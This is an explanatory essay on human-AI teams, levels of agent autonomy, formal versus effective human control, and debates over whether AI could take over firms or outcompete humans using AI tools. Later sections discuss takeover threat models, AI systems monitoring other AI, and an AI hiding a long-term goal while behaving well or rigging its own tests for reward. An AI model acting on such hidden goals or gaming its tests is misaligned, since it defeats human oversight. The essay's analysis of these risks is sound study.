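# Human-AI Hybrid Teams and Human Control over Highly Capable AI Systems

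## What a human-AI team is and what it means to control one

A human-AI team, or hybrid team, consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that jointly produce a piece of work or a decision. Examples include a doctor and the software that helps classify skin lesions, or a programmer and the coding system they hand work to. Chess players call the pairing of a person and an engine a "centaur". Researchers have written about AI as a teammate for several decades, mostly assuming that the person was the more capable member. That assumption is now false for a growing number of tasks, and in those tasks it is no longer obvious that the person adds anything, or what it means for the person to be in charge.

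The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes an older view of these teams. The Academies advise the US government on science, and their committee reviewed the research with military operations in mind. It took its idea of a team from studies of human crews, whose members share a goal, hold distinct roles and depend on one another. A soldier depends on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are tools because they cannot coordinate with the soldier. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman had argued against calling AI a teammate. He preferred terms such as "supertools", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control. The committee kept the word "team" on the grounds that armies have long worked with animals and that being on a team does not imply equal authority or responsibility.

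The committee found general agreement that the human should be in charge, partly because people are legally and morally responsible for their actions and partly because they work better when they are engaged. It was more doubtful about performance, judging that a team would outperform both the person alone and the AI alone only if the people could understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output and control it in time. Most of these conditions get harder to meet as the system's capabilities exceed what the person can understand.

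### Four questions about any team

The word "team" covers arrangements that have little in common. They differ in who proposes an answer or action, who decides whether it takes effect, how fast each side acts, and who is accountable for the result.

A recent study of human-AI teams was itself carried out by one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, built a chain of AI agents to review the experimental literature. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by acting, whereas a chatbot only answers.) The agents searched for papers, screened 15,495 records, admitted 420 papers and extracted the numbers from them. The three researchers set the rules beforehand and checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, but the agents made the decisions for nearly every paper. The researchers nevertheless take full responsibility for the paper's content and conclusions.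 Responsibility is separated from decision-making here because of speed. If a person must approve every decision, the whole team can work only at that person's pace, and letting the agents work faster means the person cannot examine each decision.

### Five common arrangements

When AI serves as an adviser, it offers an answer and a person decides what to do with it. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who consults a medical AI to classify skin lesions. She weighs the AI's classification against her own and remains accountable for the diagnosis.

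A person can also act as approver, in which case the AI plans and does the work but must ask before it acts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked this way by default, asking the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate suggests habit but does not prove carelessness, since most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Anthropic has now changed the default for most of its subscription plans to a mode that lets the agent work longer without stopping to ask.

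When one person supervises many agents, they can rarely attend to any one of them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). The cars drive more than four million miles a week, so nobody reviews each turn. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the cars can reject the staff's suggestions. The person advises and the machine decides, which reverses the roles in the clinic. When members of Congress had questions about the practice, the company had to answer them.

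Partners may instead divide the work by task. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who wants a research report on the use of generative AI. She has the agent read and summarise existing reports, while she forms hypotheses and analyses data herself. The two work in parallel, and each makes the small decisions within its own part, but she can still change the agent's contributions as she sees fit.

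Finally, in pooled judgement, the person and the AI answer the same question separately and a rule combines their answers. Suppose a valuer estimates a house's price at $300,000, a model estimates $340,000, and the agreed rule is to take the average, $320,000. If the house sells for $322,000, the average is off by $2,000, while the valuer is off by $22,000 and the model by $18,000. The average does better because the two errors are in opposite directions and partly cancel. If the house had sold for $350,000, both estimates would have been too low, and the average would have done worse than the model alone. Whoever chose the rule made the real decision, because nobody decides the individual case.

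### The user's role at five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels of autonomy. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they treat it as a choice separate from capability. Designers may require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a simple one run unattended on a narrow task. The five levels only partly match the arrangements above.

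| Level | User's role | What the user can do | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan and run the work, calling on the agent for help | AI as adviser |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the planning, edit the agent's work, take over any task | Division of labour |
| 3 | Consultant | Give feedback and direction, pause the agent, request changes | Between division of labour and approval |
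| 4 | Approver | Resolve blockages and sign off on consequential actions | Person as approver |
| 5 | Observer | Read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch | Supervision at its thinnest |

The user's role in producing the research report changes from level to level. An operator plans the work herself, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a page when asked and completes lines of code. A collaborator receives a draft plan from the agent, edits it directly and splits up the tasks. At level 3 the agent carries out the plan and asks the user about her preferences along the way. She can no longer edit anything herself, so she has to tell the agent if she wants a step removed. An approver sees the plan, but the agent doesn't ask for her opinion of it. The agent picks the datasets and the format of the report, and returns to her only for a password or to have her confirm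 a choice it has already made. An observer gets the finished report.

Level 4 requires less of the approver than Claude Code's old default did, because the agent asks for approval only when it is stuck or the action is consequential. Waymo's remote staff do not fit the scale neatly either, because they can offer advice, which an observer cannot, but the car may reject it. Pooled judgement is not on the scale because neither partner takes part in the other's work.

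Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound when nobody intervenes. They make an exception for material so complex that the user cannot follow it, because her involvement may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided on its own. Much of the dispute about hybrid teams is over how common such cases will become.

### Augmentation and synergy

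To say that a team "does better" is incomplete until one says better than whom. The researchers behind *AutoAnalysis* separated two comparisons in an earlier paper, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Many papers call synergy "complementarity", and Ferrario and colleagues write it as a condition on errors:

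L(team) < min{ L(person), L(AI) }

Here each L measures the errors made on the same set of cases. The team has to beat the better of its two members.

An invented example shows how a team can have augmentation without synergy. A person and an AI each judge the same 100 cases. The person gets 70 right and the AI gets 90, and their results overlap as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
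| Person right | 66 | 4 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

Suppose the two now work as a team, and the person sees both answers and picks one. The team is right in the 66 cases where both are right and wrong in the 6 where both are wrong. In the other 28, the result depends on whose answer she picks. If she keeps her own answer in 3 of the 4 cases where only she is right, and switches to the AI's in 15 of the 24 where only the AI is right, the team scores 66 + 3 + 15 = 84. That is 14 more than the person alone and 6 fewer than the AI alone.

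She had decent judgement about when to trust herself. She held firm three times in four when she was right and only about three times in eight when she was wrong. She still made the team worse than the AI alone, because the AI was right so much more often than it was wrong that she had many more chances to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one. If she had known exactly when to overrule the AI, the team would have scored 94, so there was room for synergy in only four cases.

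Vaccaro and colleagues found that experiments show this pattern on average, with teams doing better than people alone but worse than the better partner alone. Synergy is a limited measure of a team's worth. Ferrario and colleagues point out that two poor performers can achieve it by doing slightly less badly together. It also leaves out the time and effort the gain required. Researchers can compute it only where the right answers are known, so a person facing a new case cannot use it to decide whether to overrule the machine.

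### In the loop, on the loop, and in control

People who write about oversight usually describe a person's role by its relation to a "loop", the process by which a system makes and carries out a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave definitions for robotic weapons that lawyers still cite. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without any human input. For AI in general, a human in the loop means that the AI cannot act until a person approves, and a human on the loop means that the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in.

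Claude Code's old default put users in the loop by having them approve each step. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users tend to stop approving each step but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks, which puts them on the loop instead.

The term "human in the loop" covers several different roles. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields. In aviation the person was there to prevent harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise action, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. The user of an AI agent may now do all three while trying to do their own work. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) adds that many systems called human-in-the-loop are really AI-in-the-loop, since a person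 runs the process and the software assists.

In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Department of Defense should stop using the phrase "in the loop". He says a person's position depends on where one draws the loop. A driver who uses adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on it if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli's more serious objection is that the phrase sets no standard for what the person contributes, so even someone who isn't paying attention counts as being in the loop.

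The idea of a loop does not distinguish formal control from effective control. Formal control is the recognised right or technical means to decide, veto or stop. Effective control is the power to change what happens in the direction one wants. DiNapoli discusses a system whose operator can have formal control without effective control, the US Army's C-RAM, which detects, tracks and shoots at incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target and can therefore veto the shot. But there is usually little time before the weapon fires, and a former operator described the job as just pressing the button that authorises it. Suppose the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a rocket. An operator with a minute to spare and a second source of information could refuse, but one with a few seconds and only the system's own label cannot tell this case from the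 earlier correct ones, and so does not know when to use the veto.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer needs causal power, meaning an available action that would avert the harm. She needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to see the risk coming and to know which action would help. She needs self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive through a dull shift. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to avert the harm. The C-RAM operator in the example has causal power but lacks epistemic access. Other overseers understand the danger but lack causal power because they have only what the paper calls "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work.

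Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, reduces epistemic access because the person does not read information available to her. A NATO working group listed time to engage with the system as a separate condition of meaningful control, along with freedom of choice, influence over the system, an understanding of the situation and the ability to predict what the system will do. The National Academies reproduced the list.

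Fast agents make these conditions hard to meet even in office work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a "secretary agent" that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining requests. If she approves every message, she loses the time she meant to save, but occasional reviews of the overall pattern are too coarse to protect commitments such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. Baum and colleagues therefore propose that she exercise much of her control before the agent acts, by writing down rules, values and the conditions under which it must check with her. Afterwards, she would inspect what happened and revise the instructions.

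The proposal builds on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of a supervisor's job, which is to plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Monitoring is the hardest of these to sustain, so the proposal relies more on the other four. Control then depends on whether the agent's behaviour follows the supervisor's reasons, meaning that it would have been different if her reasons had been different. Philosophers call this condition "tracking" and pair it with "tracing", which requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and can bear moral responsibility for it.

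A gap between formal and effective control undermines responsibility. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so a person who lacks one of them may be a poor candidate for blame as well as a poor safeguard. People in that position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. An organisation may still want such a person in the loop. DiNapoli cites a list of nine purposes that a human in the loop can serve, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, taking the liability and preserving a job. Correcting errors requires effective control, but a person can be made liable, under the law or the terms of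 their job, just by being formally named as responsible.

A handover is a lasting transfer of decisions from people to AI systems. People can choose it deliberately, as when a programmer thinks it over and switches off the approval prompts, or drift into it, as when a programmer still clicks "approve" but stopped reading the prompts months ago. Formal control looks quite different in the two cases, but effective control may be much the same.

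### How capable AI is in December 2026

A highly capable system is one that does the task in hand at least as well as a skilled professional working alone, so the same system may qualify for one task and fall short on another. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and users of Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. In mathematics, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark, where the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best of 24 human experts on each of eight AI research tasks and found it 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing for experiments. In forecasting, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*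 (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. Even so, about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

### Where the views divide

Some people think humans with good AI tools can match autonomous AI systems. Others think hybrid teams are a temporary stage that ends when adding a person no longer improves on what the AI does alone. A third group expects people to stay in demand even alongside AI that outperforms them. People also disagree about whether humans should keep the final say where AI makes better decisions. The most pessimistic view is that people may lose effective control even if they keep every formal right to decide.

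## The view that people with AI tools can match autonomous AI

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), accept that AI will surpass people in software engineering, hacking, visual design and parts of scientific discovery, but they doubt that it will take charge. They argue that the contest that matters is between autonomous AI and people with AI helping them. People who fear an AI takeover usually picture a battle between AI and humanity that the more intelligent side wins, as in chess. A human chess player has to compete without an engine, but people who run a company or defend a country can use every AI tool they have.

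### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman's argument depends on how soon people can judge a piece of work. A goal is short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with winning a chess game, writing software to a specification, or designing a cheap bridge that carries a given amount of traffic. The bridge counts as short-term even though it has to stand for decades, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A goal is long-term if it requires planning over years and around many other people, such as raising a company's market value over the next decade. Nobody can assess such a plan with confidence until it has been carried out. AI that pursues short-term goals can still act by itself, and Barak and Edelman include systems that drive cars or trade shares.

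Barak and Edelman argue that AI could take control only if someone built powerful systems with long-term goals and those systems had so large an advantage in several key domains that any country or company using only short-term AI would fall badly behind. Without that advantage, people could make the long-term decisions themselves, give short-term AI most of the work, and remain competitive. Barak and Edelman assume for the sake of argument that someone will build such systems, but they dispute that the systems would have this advantage.

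A commenter on the essay objected that scientists and engineers make long-range plans too. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, but it was not obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. This is a good objection to sorting whole occupations into short-term and long-term. It is a weaker objection to the distinction itself, because a ten-year corporate strategy can't be checked the way other mathematicians could check Perelman's finished proof.

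### A firm run by a person and a firm run by AI

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Since both use AI to write software, design products and run simulations, they should be about equally good at those tasks. The all-AI firm would then have to win by making better executive decisions.

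AI could contribute to those decisions in two ways. One is as an "AI advisor" that simulates the effects of a decision and perhaps recommends one, but has to explain how the decision would improve some measure that people understand. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human executive can weigh that reason, make the decision, and later check whether market share rose.

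An "AI CEO" chooses a whole strategy that has no short explanation. The individual steps need not improve anything measurable, and the benefits come only if the firm follows the strategy to the end. Barak and Edelman compare this to a chess engine that sacrifices its queen because it has found a good answer to every possible reply. The only full explanation of the sacrifice may be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. A board that appointed such a system would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman think this is unlikely, since people can't even agree on how good human chief executives are.

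The human-led firm is at a serious disadvantage only if these unexplainable strategies are much better than the ones a person can follow, and Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that they are. They can't rule out an AI with superhuman intuition, which would be right without being able to say why, but they find nothing in the successes of deep learning to suggest it. They think a great executive's gut feelings are mostly about which measure to put first, such as market share over short-term profit, and that a person can keep making that choice.

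Barak and Edelman's contrast leaves out an AI chief executive whose strategy anyone could understand but who carries it out better than a human would, for example by reading every contract and answering every customer. They would presumably give that work to the human executive's AI staff. Whether that is enough depends on how often the staff have to wait for the executive.

### The argument from chaos

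Barak and Edelman expect AI to gain little from running the firm because the future becomes harder to predict the further ahead it is. In weather forecasting, models that need a lot of computing do much better than simple rules over days to weeks. Further out, all forecasts drift towards the seasonal average and the advantage shrinks. They think economies and other large systems of people who react to one another behave similarly. They call such systems "chaotic" loosely, to mean mainly that small differences at the start lead to large ones later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies unusually accurate forecasters known as superforecasters, similarly advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can, and to work on those in between, where effort improves the forecast.

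An invented example shows how the advantage shrinks. Suppose 80% of the variation in a product's sales is predictable in principle one month ahead, but only 10% is predictable five years ahead. A person predicts half of the predictable variation, and an AI predicts 90% of it.

| | Foreseeable | AI foresees | Person foresees | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next month | 80% | 72% | 40% | 32 points |
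| In five years | 10% | 9% | 5% | 4 points |

The AI is just as able in both rows, but at five years there is much less for its ability to work on.

It is still ahead, though, and a 4-point lead can be worth a lot to a firm that makes many bets or has close rivals. Another reader of the essay pointed out that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy with a significant advantage, while Barak and Edelman have to argue that none exists. Also, some long-range planning doesn't rely on prediction. A firm that builds up cash and keeps several suppliers is preparing for a future it can't foresee, and an AI might be better at that too.

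### Test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman also look at which people end up in charge. They take their figures from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, who compared Swedish men's cognitive scores in army entrance examinations with their occupations and earnings.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
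| Parliamentarians | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

Politicians and chief executives, who make the longer-range decisions, score lower than the professionals but earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. The heads of the largest companies average only 0.85 standard deviations above, and roughly one man in five would score higher than that if scores follow a normal distribution.

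The figures are weak evidence. Among chief executives, scores rise with company size, and earnings nearly triple. Larger companies involve more people and probably longer plans, so this pattern counts against the argument. In the comparison with doctors, the averages partly reflect how people enter each job, since medical schools select students for something close to what the army test measures, while mayors don't have to pass an exam. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that companies might do better with more intelligent chief executives, but they find it implausible that companies would pay so much and keep making that mistake.

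A larger difficulty is that every group in the table averages between 0.4 and 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Differences that small among people are weak evidence about a system far outside the human range. The data do support the more modest point that companies and voters choose leaders for more than test scores, so an AI's lead on tests need not carry over to leadership. An AI might acquire the other qualities too, though Barak and Edelman are sceptical about persuasion, noting that a person's superior intelligence helps little in getting a dog to give up a bone.

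### Reinforcement learning since 2022

The essay's account of how AI learns is out of date. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns which ones lead to a reward. Barak and Edelman wrote that this method had achieved very limited success outside games and other simple settings. The exciting advances then came from models such as GPT-3, which learned by predicting the next word in a text. AI companies still start training this way, but since 2024 they have added large amounts of reinforcement learning, rewarding models for correct answers to mathematics problems, code that passes its tests and tasks completed on a computer. This training helped produce the agents that can now do a day's programming by themselves.

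Barak and Edelman had a mathematical reason to expect difficulty. Suppose the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is then

(1 − p)^H

If p is 1%, the chance of success is 37% for a task of 100 steps but only about 1 in 23,000 for a task of 1,000 steps. A system would almost never succeed at the longer task, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. But the chance depends on p as much as on H. A model that makes a fatal mistake on only one step in 1,000 has a 37% chance of finishing the longer task. Models start out competent because they have learned to predict text, and each improvement in reliability makes longer tasks feasible.

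A day of programming is still a short-term task by Barak and Edelman's definition. Reinforcement learning has worked best where a program can check the result and the exercise can restart from the same point. Barak and Edelman credited the success of AlphaZero, a system that taught itself chess and Go, partly to its ability to return to a position and try another move. Developers can reset a coding exercise in the same way, but not ten years of a company's history. Barak and Edelman were therefore wrong about how far reinforcement learning would spread, but their claim about long-range strategy remains largely untested. It will be hard to test soon because agents this capable have not existed long enough to carry out a plan lasting years.

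Barak later restated the argument as one about specialisation, without claiming that agents would be useless or that a person must always be in the loop. He thought that most of a model's intelligence would come from predicting fixed data, and that a light additional layer could turn the result into a chatbot. He estimated that prediction took up 99.9% of the computing for GPT-3.5. Companies have since devoted much more computing to reinforcement learning, so the division is now less clear.

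### The forecasting contests of 2026

Forecasting is one part of strategy that researchers can measure well. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. In the spring of 2026, people took the top two places and an AI came third, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. An AI won for the first time in September, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August, while the contest was still running.

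Luck matters a good deal in a contest of fifty questions. De Neufville compares Cup results to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen, the company whose AI came third in the spring.

The statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots comes from a more controlled Metaculus comparison, in which both teams answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August. The p-value was 0.935, so if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

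The results are similar on another benchmark, ForecastBench. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably matched the best human forecasters.

Barak and Edelman's argument would predict a tie if both sides had already found nearly everything that was foreseeable. *The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench, found that none of 527 forecasters demonstrably beat the market price they were shown, which gives some support to the idea of a ceiling on forecasting accuracy. But a market price already combines what many people know, so it can be hard to beat even when much remains to be foreseen.

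Another possible explanation for the tie is that the bots are still improving and happen to be passing the human level now. They were 20 points behind a year earlier. If the gap stayed near zero for several more seasons while the underlying models kept improving, that would be stronger evidence of a ceiling at the human level. If the bots pulled well ahead, that would show there was no such ceiling.

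The questions are also too short-term. Before the near-ties of 2026, Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, pointed out in *Not So Fast* that Metaculus's comparisons used only short-term questions, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. Barak and Edelman claim that AI's advantage is large at short range and fades at long range, and a tie on short-term questions can't show whether it fades. A better test would give the same forecasters questions that resolve in a month, a year and five years, and measure whether the gap between strong and weak forecasters narrows as the range increases.

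Forecasts of AI itself suggest that forecasters still have room to improve. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. A better forecaster could correct errors that keep going in the same direction. If the future were simply too chaotic to predict, forecasts should miss in both directions.

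A chief executive also needs to know what would happen if the firm chose one option over another. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI was significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to believed that AI still trailed the top superforecasters, though they expected gradual improvement. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game that imitates the world in a simple way. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows, which nobody can do with a real company.

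The human forecasters in the tie may have used AI themselves. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and to supplement their own analysis. If the Metaculus professionals do so as well, the 2026 comparison is close to the one Barak and Edelman wanted, between people using AI tools and AI alone. In that case, people with AI tools have matched AI alone so far, but only on short-range questions.

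### Speed, copies and hidden goals

Chaos makes long plans less useful, but it also gives an advantage to the firm that is first to notice its plan is out of date and make a new one. De Neufville considers speed and capacity for research to be AI's main advantage in forecasting, ahead of judgement. He writes that a model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week.

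Barak and Edelman can answer that the human executive's AI staff are just as fast. They compare an AI's speed and number of copies to a computer's clock speed and number of parallel processors, which are resources people can use too. They argue that since the invention of language, what humanity can achieve has depended more on the resources of whole societies than on any one person's intelligence. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more previous work to build on, and people with AI tools would have even more to build on.

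This answer is convincing for an executive who makes a dozen large decisions a year, because taking a few days over each one does the firm little harm. It is much less convincing for a business where a person must approve thousands of decisions a day, because that business has to accept the delay or let the AI decide.

Copies raise a similar problem, since a wholly AI firm could put its best manager in charge of every division at once. But adding forecasters to a team doesn't always improve its forecasts. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, far more than the ten best bots did, and *FutureEval Spring Results* also reports that performance began to decline once a team grew past about ten bots. Those bots varied in quality, so the results don't show how 274 copies of the best one would do. Still, copies of one system would tend to make the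 same mistakes, so averaging their answers would remove few of them. Extra copies would probably help more with carrying out a strategy than with choosing it.

The objection about goals is more serious for human control, because the human-led firm is safe only if its AI staff have no long-term plans of their own. Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives. They argue that such training will consistently produce a long-term goal only if that goal is related to the training objective.

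Barak and Edelman give the example of an AI programmer that earns a reward for each piece of code that passes its tests, and that later gets to write the tests as well. They think it would not write a faulty test and accept a low reward on that task in order to collect easy rewards afterwards, because training rewarded each task separately and never the total. GPT-3 behaves as they would expect. It does not fill the page with the word "blah", though a model that maximised its total score might, since the next "blah" is very easy to predict after about ten repetitions.

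They also doubt that a system would learn very different abilities on the job. A worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year, while they expected future models to train on around a trillion. That equals half a million years of work, although the essay gives the figure as five million.

The weak point is that training rewards behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A system that did its tasks well so that people would keep using it until it could pursue something else would earn the same rewards as a system with no further aim. Barak and Edelman address whether such goals must emerge in every system, but one powerful system with a dangerous goal could do great harm. In a footnote, they accept that training in short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals, but they think preventing this would be easier than giving the right values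 to an AI designed to care about the long term.

That position was easier to defend when AI systems were usually trained to predict the next word. An agent that learns from tasks with many steps has to plan ahead to earn its reward, so its training is less clearly short-term. Barak and Edelman would use short-term systems to monitor other AI and to help write software with mathematical proofs of its security, which would also protect against human attackers. This defence works only if people can tell that the monitoring systems really are short-term.

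## The view that hybrid teams are a passing stage

Barak and Edelman's human-led firm relies on AI that advises people or does short tasks for them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that AI used in this way will lose to AI that acts by itself. He is answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The software scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, as distinct from an agent, which makes the same calculation and then carries out the best action itself.

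Gwern makes an economic argument, that people cause delay and cost money, and an argument about intelligence, that a system learns more when it can act. The economic argument would apply even if tools and agents were equally intelligent. If he is right, people will drop out of each kind of work once AI is good enough at it. They might still find other work through comparative advantage, but not because they improve what the AI does.

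### Delay and labour cost

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a decision takes, even infinitely fast software can make the decision at most 1/h times as fast. In Gwern's example, a human overseer causes half of a trading program's delay, so faster software can at most double its speed.

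By the same rule, the person holds up more work as the AI improves. Suppose an AI drafts a document, a person takes one minute to approve it, and the AI then starts on the next one.

| AI's time | Person's time | Total | Output without the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 1.1 times as much |
| 0.9 minutes | 1 minute | 1.9 minutes | 2.1 times as much |
| 0.09 minutes | 1 minute | 1.09 minutes | 12 times as much |

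She works just as fast in the last row as in the first. The firm could restore the output by hiring more people to approve documents in parallel, but wages would then make up most of the cost of each document. Gwern concludes that a firm may eventually prefer an AI that is worse than the team in other respects if it is much faster or cheaper.

People also make mistakes. Gwern doubts that human pilots still make airliners safer, because human error now causes the great majority of accidents. This is weak evidence, since accident counts leave out the accidents that pilots prevented. His stronger argument is that people who rarely act lose their skills, as drivers who follow GPS directions do, and may end up causing more errors than they correct.

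His other example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software ran up heavy losses before the staff could find the fault and stop it. Gwern thinks no firm in that business could have stayed profitable with many people in the loop, but the case also shows the risk of removing them. He accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

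### How acting improves learning

Gwern's argument about intelligence starts from the fact that an agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose only to give advice. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, assuming the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

Part of the argument is about where good data comes from. A system might have to find the temperature at which a material melts, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. If it can choose its own tests, it can try 500 degrees, then 250 or 750, and keep halving the range until it has the answer after about 10 tests. If it has to learn from tests at random temperatures, it needs about 1,000, because most of them are far from the melting point and don't narrow the range. In simple problems of this kind, the number of tests grows with log(1/ε) for a system that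 chooses its tests and with 1/ε for one that doesn't, where ε is the acceptable error as a fraction of the range.

Some skills are almost impossible to learn without trial and error. A recording of a robot arm moving at random would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied the recording would have nothing to imitate. An arm that tries its best guess and adjusts can build on each small success. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which led to positions that never appeared in those games.

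Gwern also argues that commercial tools tend to turn into agents. YouTube used to recommend whichever video a person seemed most likely to watch next. Google then trained the system to account for the later effects of its recommendations, and the lead researcher called the result the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The system has learned to steer users, though it still looks like an adviser because they choose what to watch.

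These examples show that systems learn better by acting, but not that a finished system has to act without approval. AlphaGo practised against itself, where mistakes did no harm, and DeepMind could then have used it only to advise a human player. Gwern's argument is stronger for work that can't be simulated well, such as running a company, because the system has to learn from real events, and waiting for each approval slows that learning.

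### Three stages in each field of work

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, writing for the research group ACS in 2023, described three periods that each field of work may go through. In the human period, people are stronger than AI. In the cyborg period, teams of people and AI do better than either alone. In the AI period, AI beats people, and a team does about as well as the AI by itself. Some fields may never reach the AI period, and others may skip the cyborg period or pass through it very quickly.

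Gwern has a similar scale, which the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge quotes. On it, AI in a field goes from subhuman to human to superhuman, and finally to "ultrahuman", when no person can improve its results at all.

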